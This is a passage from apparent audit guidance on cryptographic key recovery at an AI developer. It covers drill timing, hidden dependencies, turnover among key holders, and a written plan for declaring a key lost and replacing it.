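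The auditor should also record how long recovery took, including travel, from the first telephone call to the first decrypted file, and compare that with how long the developer can manage without the key. A four-day recovery is fine for an archive, but far too slow for the key that approves an urgent correction to a running model.

The drill reports should list the dependencies that staff found and what they did about each one. If staff found none in the first drill, it was probably too easy, perhaps because the usual administrators were there to supply whatever was missing. The auditor can pick one item on the list, such as a safe combination kept on a server, and ask to see where it is now.

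An auditor can easily find departures by comparing the list of key holders with the current staff list. Departures are common even in a careful organisation. Between November 2023 and November 2025, IANA's ceremony agendas included replacing five of its 14 crypto officers and two of its seven recovery share holders. For each departure, the auditor should check when the successor proved that their share worked and whether the remaining holders split the key again.

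The developer needs a written plan for a key that cannot be recovered. The plan should name who can declare the key lost and which searches they must finish first. Staff must then stop any software still encrypting to that key, tell the people who relied on it, and register a new key or start retraining. They should keep the encrypted files, because a forgotten copy of the key may still turn up.
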